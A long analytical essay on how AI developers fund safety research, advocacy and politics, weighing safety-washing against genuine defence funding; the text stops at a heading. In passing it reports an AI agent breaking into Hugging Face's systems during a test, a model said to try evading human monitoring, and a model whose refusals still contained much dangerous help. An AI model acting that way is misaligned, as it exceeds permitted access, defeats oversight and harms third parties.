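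Taylor has defended the close link by arguing that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. But the link also supports the critics' worry, because a rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion on paper, more than it promised to invest in a year. Its directors therefore have a financial reason not to fund research or campaigns that might lead to such a rule, even if nobody at the company asks them to hold back. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark also gets its money from drug companies it controls, but the critics quoted in the Chronicle point out that its board is fully independent.

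The terms of the small community grants look good, since the money is unrestricted and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 even though it belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that scrutinises the Foundation. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Peabody Coal, by contrast, stopped funding the St. Louis NAACP after it criticised coal.

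### Research grants that somebody else awards

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the four companies founded. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first, but in June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The companies didn't push Meridian out, but they ended up with control of the remaining money, and the Forum could have looked for another outside administrator.

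So far the choice of projects doesn't look like selective funding, since some of the results could easily embarrass the companies that paid. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million in total. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users' wishes, and others measure how much AI helps people with cyberattacks or biological threats.

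The fund's weakness is that it is small. OpenAI alone had roughly $13 billion in revenue in 2025, or about the size of the whole fund every seven hours.

OpenAI gave up more control when it supported the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute created to fund alignment research. In February 2026 OpenAI promised it $7.5 million, about a fifth of a total that then exceeded £27 million, Business Today reports. The institute chooses the projects through a process that predates the gift, and a separate charity administers the grant. OpenAI can't pick the researchers, though it can refuse to give again. The pledge is about 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

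OpenAI keeps more influence when it sets the topic itself. In August 2026 it awarded grants to 14 outside policy projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the grants as a way for others to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). Choosing think tanks from different political camps makes it less likely that they will all agree with OpenAI. But a dozen papers on how to share the economic gains of AI could also crowd out the question of how fast companies should build it.

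In a smaller program from late 2025, OpenAI offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI. Critics called it "grantwashing," fearing that such grants would give researchers a conflict of interest without addressing the biggest risks.

### Credits and access instead of cash

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $1 billion for grants. OpenAI, the company, announced a separate $1 billion commitment on 3 September 2026. It consists of subsidised access to the company's own cybersecurity tools, plus training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It is for organisations such as water utilities, power grid operators and community banks.

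In October the British government promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The government did not say when the lab would start or over what period it would spend its own money.

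A credit can cost a company much less than its face value. Suppose OpenAI spends 40p on computing for every £1 of credit used. The gift then costs OpenAI £40 million if the lab uses all £100 million, and £10 million if it uses a quarter. But if OpenAI's data centres are full, each £1 of credit used displaces paid use and costs close to the full £1. Outsiders can't tell which case applies, so they shouldn't add credits to cash at face value.

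Credits may also bring OpenAI customers, since a water utility that learns to protect itself with the company's tools may keep paying for them when the subsidy ends. The credits still help, because small utilities can rarely afford good security, but the prospect of later sales gives OpenAI a reason to offer tools where the utility might have preferred money to hire an engineer.

OpenAI made its cybersecurity promise less than two months after one of its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same day, it launched Astra, a model that OpenAI says sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The timing is consistent with wanting to repair its reputation, and also with believing that the new model had made attacks more likely.

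Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the only programme in the table that changed how a company released its own product. Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back from the public in April, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of defenders first so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. The flaws were also a good argument for Anthropic's political campaign, and it cited Mythos when announcing its second large political gift that July.

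### The Brockmans and Leading the Future

A *super PAC* may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports lighter regulation of AI and a single federal law. Election filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $12.5 million each, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The four supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million the super PAC had reported by the end of March 2026.

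The group claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by the technology industry, finds only $80.8 million in the network's filings. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and some may be unpaid pledges.

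One pledge was certainly not paid in full. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes a June 2026 message in which Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company. Some employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

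OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represents the company's views. Election filings support the first claim, since they list the couple as donors, not the company. But the separation between his spending and the company is less clear, because press reports say that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised Brockman on his political spending and discussed a super PAC with Andreessen's firm before the launch. Brockman also owns part of OpenAI, so he would lose money from a rule that costs the company money.

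The super PAC Leading the Future's largest fight was against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped lead the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and then ran for Congress. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had wanted a stricter act than the one the governor signed. He lost the primary. The governor had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the act's reporting duties and penalties, and the group supported the final version.

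Its money then dried up. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter. After the election, Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $27.9 million of spending by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by those that wanted stronger rules. (Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's spending at $37.3 million, which is still less.)

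### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI itself, and not just its president, paid for a campaign in California. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The governor vetoed the bill that October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it.

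Other child-safety groups opposed the compromise. That March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The signatories said that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that a company responsible for harm shouldn't write the rules on it. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospital stays of teenagers who had used ChatGPT.

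By this time the sponsors had paused the measure and were negotiating with the legislature instead. The new Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition emailed child-safety organisations and asked them to endorse a list of policies. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but neither the emails nor the coalition's website mentioned the company, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned of OpenAI's involvement.

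That makes the coalition a front group. In OpenAI's favour, it had publicly announced its partnership with Common Sense Media, so anyone who looked up the act could have found the connection, and the policies on the list were fairly uncontroversial. But the uncontroversial policies make the omission harder to explain, because if child-safety groups would have endorsed them anyway, naming the funder would have done little harm. OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

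The endorsements would have been valuable because legislators expect a technology company, but not a parents' group, to favour rules the company can live with. AT&T got the same kind of help when a homeless shelter wrote in favour of its merger, though in that case the shelter knew who was paying it.

OpenAI later supported a different bill. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, lists requirements that the company strongly backs, including age checks, pre-release risk assessments and independent audits. O’Leary openly mentions the company's earlier work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The list doesn't include a right for families to sue, which had been one of the critics' main concerns.

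### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also used the courts against some of the non-profits criticising it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was suing the company for $134 billion over its restructuring. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits, including the San Francisco Foundation and other members of Eyes on OpenAI, for their internal communications about organising and funding. It was looking for ties to Musk.

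A company facing a claim of that size had some reason to ask whether its opponent was paying for a campaign against it. But the recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A small charity that has never heard from Musk may still have to hire lawyers and search years of emails, and other charities will notice. Robert Ross, who had served on the commission that advised OpenAI on its philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing".

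The subpoenas and the grant to PICO California went to members of the same coalition within months of each other. No evidence suggests that OpenAI planned them together. Still, a charity deciding whether to criticise OpenAI in 2026 couldn't be sure whether to expect a generous, unconditional grant or a demand for its emails.

### The charge that OpenAI's giving covers resistance to rules

Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in 2026, promising to work with independent auditors. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, notes that he also gave money to Leading the Future, which was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize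 where public opinion is". On this view, the safety grants, like the speeches, are a response to public opinion.

*OpenAI Report Card* adds that the company dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the one responsible for preparing against severe risks, which it closed shortly before the Hugging Face breach. If so, it was promising money for outside defences while cutting a team that watched its own models. The staff may have carried on their work elsewhere in the company, though.

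OpenAI and its allies say they are not against regulation. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits, and it supported the children's bill. These requests are specific and would bind OpenAI too, but they came after scandals had made some regulation more likely, when a company has good reason to help write it.

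The evidence shows a company that has opposed some strict bills and then supported rules closer to its own proposals, while its president funded candidates who wanted lighter rules. It doesn't show that anybody designed the grants as cover. No internal document has emerged like the one in which Philip Morris planned to judge its youth programmes by the laws legislators passed. The Alignment Project grant would also work poorly as cover, because few voters have heard of it.

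The comparison also depends on whose money is included. OpenAI as a company pledged $10 million to its child-safety campaign and, according to Wilkins, spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million the year before. It promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and paid part of the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. The cash sums for politics and outside research are about the same size, and both are tiny compared with the company's revenue. Critics who count Brockman's $25 million as political spending by OpenAI because he runs the company should also count the Foundation's $130million as safety spending, since nine of the Foundation's directors also help run the company.

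### The charge that Anthropic's support for rules serves Anthropic

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The total is a little under 1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of close to $5 billion, and a much smaller share of its 2026 revenue. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, so no filing confirms the full amount, although a spokesman confirmed the first gift to CNBC.

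By mid-2026 Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The group opposes federal laws that override state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. It is tied to three PACs that support candidates, but Anthropic barred it from using either of the company's two gifts to influence an election.

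The bar on election spending is weaker than it sounds because money is interchangeable. Suppose the group wants to spend $50 million on public education and $50 million on elections. If Anthropic pays $40 million of the education budget, other donors need to cover only the remaining $10 million, and the rest of their money can go to elections. The condition would limit election spending only if Anthropic gave more than the group already wanted to spend on education.

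Anthropic's opponents accuse it of *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Gage lists the belief that regulation entrenches established companies among the views of Leading the Future's backers. The argument is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and security cost any developer $30 million a year, that is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for a start-up with $300 million.

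Anthropic answered the charge in February, saying that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful and dangerous models. This would exempt the start-up in the example, but not a challenger that had just grown too large for the exemption. That challenger would be a more serious competitor than the start-up.

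The charge is more convincing for some of Anthropic's policies than for others.

| Policy Anthropic supports | How it could help Anthropic | How it could hurt Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety information | Competitors must do what it already does | Very little |
| Compulsory testing and independent evaluation | The cost weighs more on smaller competitors | Delays to its own releases |
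| Government power to block dangerous models | Could stop a competitor's model | Could stop its own, and the strongest models would face it first |
| Limits on chip exports and on copying models | Holds back Chinese competitors | Very little |

The last row is the best evidence for self-interest. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against *distillation attacks*, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both would directly protect its business. Anthropic gives national security as its reason and may well be sincere, but neither policy would require it to sacrifice anything.

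Anthropic's support for a power to block models is the best evidence against the charge. A developer that recently built a model it thought too dangerous to release would be among the first affected, and a company interested only in its market position could have asked only for audits. However, asking for a strict law carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to pass it soon, and the request makes Anthropic look responsible to customers and recruits. Its support would be stronger evidence if a bill with that power came close to passing.

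The two political camps also agree on more than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards and disagree mainly about whether a federal law should override state laws. Even on that question, Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override them, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called overriding the states "too blunt".

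Anthropic's accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders supplied most of Leading the Future's money, has invested in OpenAI, which is as much an incumbent as Anthropic. The firm would profit from lighter rules on large developers even if they didn't help start-ups.

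## Whether the motive changes the value of the money

Even if critics are right that AI developers fund safety only to protect themselves, a laboratory they pay to detect new viruses will still detect them. That settles the matter for people who think only results count. Others would still hesitate, because a self-interested donor may stop giving when safety becomes expensive, the gift may give the company legitimacy it shouldn't have, and whoever takes the money may share the blame for how the company earned it.

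### Friedman's charge

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman wrote that companies often use social responsibility as a "cloak" for things they would do anyway. His example is a large employer in a small town that pays for local amenities, which helps it recruit good staff and may reduce theft and sabotage. The company describes the spending as a duty to society and gains goodwill as a by-product. Friedman called this "hypocritical window dressing", but he couldn't summon much indignation because he thought managers should serve their shareholders.

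Friedman objected far more to sincere giving than to giving out of self-interest. A manager who gives away shareholders' money is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected or necessarily knowing anything about social problems. On his view, calling a profitable gift socially responsible disguises self-interest, and a manager has no right to make an unprofitable one.

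Friedman made exceptions for people who spend their own money and for corporations with a charitable purpose, such as a hospital. His complaint about unauthorised taxes therefore wouldn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The suspicion that its giving is disguised self-interest would remain, because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI.

### Only results count

If a self-interested gift isn't wrong in itself, it seems sensible to judge it by its effects. The best argument for this view is the damage people do when they judge gifts by motive instead. Daniel Pallotta's company ran fundraising events for AIDS and breast cancer charities and raised more than $305 million in nine years. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year from it, the outcry put the company out of business. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

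Newman and Cain (2014) tell his story in *Tainted Altruism* to introduce four experiments on mixed motives. In two of them, people read about someone acting selfishly and rated that person's morality from 1 to 9. Some read a version in which a charity also benefited.

| Story | Rating when no charity benefited | Rating when a charity benefited |
|---|---|---|
| A man volunteers where a woman works, to win her affection (a coffee shop or a homeless shelter) | 5.62 | 4.75 |
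| A business owner spends millions to promote his shops (on advertising or on donations) | 6.34 | 5.70 |
| The same owner, with a reminder that he could have done the other thing | 5.49 | 6.53 |

People thought worse of the man who helped the homeless than of the one who served coffee. Newman and Cain argue that charity makes people imagine a purer version of the same act, while plain selfishness doesn't make them imagine any charity. The result reversed when people were reminded of the missing comparison, as the last row shows. When one group read both stories about the volunteer, they rated him about equally moral in each and thought the shelter work did more good. People don't seem to endorse the harsher judgement once they notice it.

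In another experiment, people imagined that they ran a charity and had to choose a fundraiser. On average they gave up about $173,000 in funds for the charity to avoid hiring one who would profit more. People who imagined running a company gave up only $59,000.

The experiment closest to corporate giving had a less dramatic result. The clothing company Gap had pledged half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Readers who learned only about the donation rated Gap 7.12 for morality. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it 5.93, almost the same as the 5.86 from readers who knew nothing about the donation. They also liked Gap less than the uninformed readers did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So learning about the profit cancelled the moral credit for the donation, but didn't clearly leave Gap worse off than if it had given nothing.

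These experiments describe how people judge, which may not be how they should. But they give people reason to question their judgment if they think worse of OpenAI for funding outbreak detection than of a developer that funds none.

### What a motive predicts

Newman and Cain suggest that people may care about motives because real altruism predicts later generosity. This gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to look at motive.

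Suppose two companies each fund a laboratory that needs five years to build something useful. Both give the same amount in the first year, then decide each year whether to renew. One company wants the thing built and has a 95% chance of renewing each time. The other wants to impress lawmakers, whose attention wanders, and has a 70% chance. The laboratory's chance of getting all four renewals it needs is 81% from the first company and 24% from the second.

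Companies have reduced this kind of support before. Meta paid less for its Oversight Board once American politicians wanted less moderation. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) points out that Facebook was once a significant funder of news but later sharply reduced the news reaching its users. Google, in Tofel's view, largely reversed course after it detected insufficient gratitude and growing support for regulation. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel doesn't tell them to refuse it, but he advises them to assume that it will stop.

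Self-interest can be a more reliable motive than sincerity. Oil companies can sell the methane they don't leak, so they will probably keep fixing leaks whoever is in charge, while a sincere executive can leave. Knowing a firm's motive helps predict whether it will keep spending, which matters when the spending protects the public at some cost to the firm. It matters less when the firm pays everything in advance, since a charity that already has five years' money in the bank needn't care much why the donor gave it.

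### Standing the company shouldn't have

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings defines philanthropy without assuming anything about why people give, and she accepts that it often does good. In the Examining Ethics interview *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she asks who ends up in control. Her example is the Gates Foundation's offer to help fund American states' applications for federal education grants if the states could show that they were following the foundation's priorities for school reform. Perhaps nobody was acting selfishly, and the pupils may have gained. But voters lost some of their say over schools to a rich donor, as they might have through a large campaign contribution.

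On this view, a developer's safety programme is a problem even if it works and the developer means well, because the company whose product creates a danger also gets to choose which defences society builds against it. Officials come to consult the company as a partner, though nobody voted for that. A partner can also gain public standing from the association. A third of the adults surveyed said that Drinkaware's partnership with the British health agency improved their opinion of the charity.

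Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism, as when a donor gives a poor person ten dollars' worth of soap because the donor doesn't trust them with ten dollars. She excuses gifts of things the recipient couldn't buy even with the money, such as vaccines where none are for sale. By that test, the early access to Mythos that Anthropic gave was a defensible gift, because the model wasn't on sale. Credits for products that anyone can buy are harder to defend.

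Friedman makes a similar complaint from the other end of politics, since he too thought that unelected managers had no business making public policy. The obvious reply to both is that elected governments often don't act. Saunders-Hastings grants this and doesn't want to hand everything to the state. Rob Reich, another political theorist, who wrote the chapter on foundations in *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*, partly answers the complaint. He argues that a large foundation fits awkwardly in a democracy because it answers to neither voters nor customers. But it can justify its existence by paying for slow, risky experiments that governments avoid and whose results the public can later adopt or reject.

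### Complicity

The last objection concerns the recipient. A gambling clinic that depends on a bookmaker's donations is funded partly by its own patients' losses. Many universities refuse tobacco money for similar reasons, and the University of Sydney was among the first, in 1982, according to The Conversation.

This argument is weak because refusing the money leaves it with the company. A gambling clinic that turns down a share of its patients' losses doesn't reduce those losses. Complicity is more plausible when the recipient comes to need the company to prosper, or when the recipient's good name helps the company to sell. Peter Adams, who studies the alcohol, tobacco and gambling industries, treats complicity as a matter of degree in *Moral Jeopardy* (2014). Adams (2007) proposed five things for a recipient to examine: whether its purpose conflicts with the donor's, how much it relies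 on the money, how harmful the product is, how visibly the gift links the two names, and how directly the money reaches it.

### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit SecureBio has two divisions. Detection looks for outbreaks, and the other tests how much AI models could help somebody cause one. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million.

Detection reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which viruses to look for, so it could catch an engineered virus that isn't on any list. SecureBio plans to use the grant to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. If cases doubled every four days, an outbreak would grow almost sevenfold in the 11 days saved. The grant also pays for swabs in three more cities and for more sequencing. The laboratory could already process more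 than 80 samples a week, but ran well below that because it couldn't afford the supplies, which is good evidence that the grant pays for work that wasn't happening.

Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, explained publicly why he took the money. He first discussed the idea in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI and later moved to the Foundation. Kaufman's colleagues mostly replied that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers. He thought they had a point, but that the world would need early warning even if OpenAI stopped, because other developers were also moving quickly.

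He had worried that the money might make SecureBio gentler with OpenAI, whose models it evaluates. That worry was tested in April 2026, when the Foundation had been encouraging for months but hadn't decided. SecureBio's AI team had eight days with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it published its findings while the grant was pending. It reported that the model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. The model refused dangerous requests fairly consistently, but some refusals still contained much of the help the user had asked for.

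That is decent evidence of independence, because the team had something to lose. But it isn't conclusive, since the report was mixed rather than damning, and Kaufman says Shavit was very clear that the Foundation didn't want to influence the evaluations. Kaufman fears that evaluators could slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to, and a single report can't rule that out. He also points to closer ties than the grant. OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs for the evaluation, and developers decide who may test a model before release.

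SecureBio has some protection against these pressures. The grant can pay only for Detection, which has its own leaders and budget, and it puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may say. Under SecureBio's rules for evaluations, no payment may depend on the results, and a developer can ask to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

Adams's five questions give a mixed picture of the grant:

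| Question | SecureBio's grant |
|---|---|
| Do the purposes conflict? | Not over detection, but OpenAI also sells models that could help an attacker |
| How much does SecureBio rely on it? | Kaufman thinks that refusing OpenAI-linked money would have cost about six months, and that refusing all AI-linked money would have forced deep cuts or a change of work |
| How harmful is the product? | Possibly very, though nobody has yet traced a pandemic to an AI model |
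| How visible is the link? | SecureBio announced the grant and thanked the Foundation |
| How direct is it? | The money comes from the Foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's |

Kaufman's largest concern was that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover. Although the Foundation made the grant, the company could cite it as proof that somebody was dealing with the danger, and so avoid costlier measures that would reduce the risk more. He has some reason to worry, since OpenAI already lists support for outside work on threat detection among its own biodefence commitments. But Kaufman doubts that the effect is large. He points out that many people still think of engineered viruses as science fiction, so a company seeking good publicity could do better by paying for museum tickets or repairing schools after a storm.

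### The net gain as a sum

Political cover is a cost, so it belongs in the same sum as the benefit. Let *B* be the direct benefit of the grant to the public. (In the firm's own calculation, B stood for its side benefits.) Let *W* be what a useful rule would be worth to the public, and let q0 and q1 be the chances that the rule passes without the grant and with it. Then

net gain = B − (q0 − q1)W

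Every number that follows is invented. Suppose faster detection is worth $300 million to the public, counting the deaths it might prevent, and that a law requiring strong safeguards on AI models would be worth $100 billion.

| Fall in the chance of the law | Cost of that fall | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.3 percentage points | $300 million | $0 |
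| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | −$700 million |

The grant does net harm if it lowers the chance that the law passes by more than B/W, which is 0.3 percentage points, even though the detector works in every row.

The calculation also shows when the motive matters. Suppose the law would cost OpenAI $5 billion, and a manager there gave $17.2 million purely to make the law less likely. The gift pays for itself only if it lowers the law's chance of passing by at least 0.34 percentage points. That reduction would cost the public $344 million, so if the manager was right that the gift would pay for itself, it did more harm than good. In general, a gift that earns back its cost through politics alone must do more than W/L dollars of good per dollar given to avoid net harm, where L is the law's cost to the firm. Here W/L is $20. A donor with no political aim may still provide political cover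 by accident, but there is no reason to assume it would lower the law's chances by that much.

Some corrections push the answer one way and some the other.

- *The work might have happened anyway.* If refusing the grant would have delayed faster detection by only six months, B is the value of those six months, perhaps $100 million. The break-even point falls to 0.1 points. On the other hand, the donors who would have stepped in can now fund something else, and that counts towards B.
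- *Detection makes the law less valuable.* If early warning would stop some of the attacks that the law aims to prevent, W is smaller.
- *The grant may make the law more likely.* SecureBio's announcement told readers that leading AI models now outscore every expert it has tested. A legislator might conclude that the country needs stricter rules, in which case the net gain is larger than B.

One grant to a little-known non-profit probably changes the chance of a law by far less than 0.3 points. Kaufman calls it a rounding error beside the commercial pressure on OpenAI. But if many recipients reason this way, they can do harm together. Suppose 20 grants each fund useful work worth $100 million to the public, or $2 billion in all, but together lower the chance of the law by 3 points, which costs the public $3 billion. The programme then does $1 billion of net harm. Yet if one recipient withdraws,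 the company still has 19 grants to advertise, so the chance of the law barely changes and the public loses $100 million of useful work. Each recipient is therefore right to accept, even though the public would be better off if they all refused.

### What a recipient can do

Refusing isn't the only option, because recipients can influence most of the terms in the sum.

Recipients can reduce the political cover a grant gives its donor by saying plainly how much of the problem the money leaves unsolved, which worked in Hagmann and colleagues' experiment on the green energy nudge. SecureBio wrote that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and effort. Kaufman also asked people to keep pressing OpenAI to slow down and not to accept the grant as an excuse. He wouldn't put such appeals in SecureBio's technical reports, because he thinks readers would then dismiss the findings.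 A recipient could also ask for a clause that forbids the donor to cite the grant when lobbying. A sincere donor would lose very little by agreeing to it.

Grantees can ask for several years of funding at once, so that the donor can't use renewal as a threat until the money runs out. A critic told Kaufman that this would have been a real gesture of independence from OpenAI. He replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding and that this might have been a mistake.

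Donors can attach conditions that restrict where their money goes. Saunders-Hastings would limit tax relief to unrestricted gifts, because conditions give donors control. In SecureBio's case a condition had the opposite effect, because restricting the grant to Detection kept the money away from the people who evaluate OpenAI's models.

They can also look for other donors, though in AI safety this is only a partial solution. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A charity that replaces OpenAI's money with this kind of funding escapes one company's influence but still gains when the industry's shares rise.

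Tofel makes two further suggestions for newsrooms that would suit any recipient. They should name the AI company behind the money even when it arrives through an intermediary. They should also spend more on scrutinising AI companies as they accept more money from them, which would make a useful rule more likely.

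## Signs that separate real AI defence funding from safety-washing

Legislators, journalists and voters can't observe whether a company wants its *defence funding* (money for protecting society against misuse or failure of AI) to work, but they can find out who chooses the recipients, how much the company has paid and what its lobbyists are asking for. Some of these signs are much better evidence of its intentions than others.

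### How a sign counts as evidence

Call a funder committed if it would go on paying even when nobody gave it credit. A sign is useful if committed funders show it more often than uncommitted ones, or less often. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of committed funders that show the sign divided by the share of uncommitted funders that do. It changes the odds that a funder is committed as follows:

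posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a donor is committed before anyone looks at the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If 500 out of 2,000 donors are committed, the prior odds are 1 to 3. The percentages below are invented.

| Sign | Committed donors that show it | Uncommitted donors that show it | Likelihood ratio | Donors left (committed, uncommitted) |
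|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets an outside body choose the projects | 60% | 20% | 3 | 300, 300 |
| Pays for work that could embarrass it | 50% | 10% | 5 | 150, 30 |
| Announces the gift just after a scandal | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 45, 18 |

Of the 63 donors that show all three signs, 45 are committed, so a donor with all three has a 71% chance of being committed. The formula gives the same answer, since 1/3 × 3 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, or odds of 5 to 2.

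That calculation counts much of the same evidence twice, because the first two signs are related. Once an outside body chooses the projects, some of them will probably embarrass the donor, whatever the donor wants. Suppose that among donors who let an outside body choose, 75% of the committed ones and 50% of the uncommitted ones end up paying for embarrassing work. The second ratio is then 1.5 instead of 5, and the chance that the donor is committed falls from 71% to 43%.

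The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the example, 40% of committed donors and 80% of uncommitted ones choose the projects themselves, so a donor's doing this halves the odds that it is committed.

Nobody has measured how much each sign should shift the odds that a funder is committed to safety. That would require a list of funders whose motives are known, and court files mainly supply uncommitted ones from the tobacco industry. The strengths given below are therefore rough judgements. A strong sign might multiply or divide the odds by five, and a weak one by less than two. The signs are also better evidence of a funder's motive than of the funding's effect.

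### Who controls the money

*Paying for work that could embarrass the funder* is a strong sign of real defence funding. An outsider can count the grants that might produce bad news about the funder's product, then check whether any bad news came out. The best historical support is the "truth" campaign, which used tobacco money to attack the tobacco industry.

A company can appear to support independent criticism while funding critics only on minor issues or keeping a right to delay publication. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings. Those are good terms, but they will be more convincing once a team has published findings that OpenAI dislikes.

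*Control given up* is also a strong sign, and the governing documents usually settle whether a funder has done it, because they show who picks the recipients, who can edit the results and who appoints the board. The tobacco companies' money produced much better adverts under an outside board than under Philip Morris. But an arrangement can look more independent than it is. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the AI Safety Fund, wrote in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently. Its earlier *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* explained that the committee advising Meridian would include experts from AI companies as well as outside experts.

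*Renewal beyond the funder's discretion* is a moderate sign of real funding. It can be measured in years by dividing the money the funder can't take back by the recipient's yearly costs. Meta's irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board held enough for only a few years. Philip Morris International's 12-year pledge to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World lasted six years. The usual imitation is a long pledge that the funder can reduce. Short grants count only slightly against a funder, because ordinary charities make them too.

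These signs tend to come from a single decision about how to set up a programme, so the strongest should count in full and the others only a little.

### How much money, and whether it arrives

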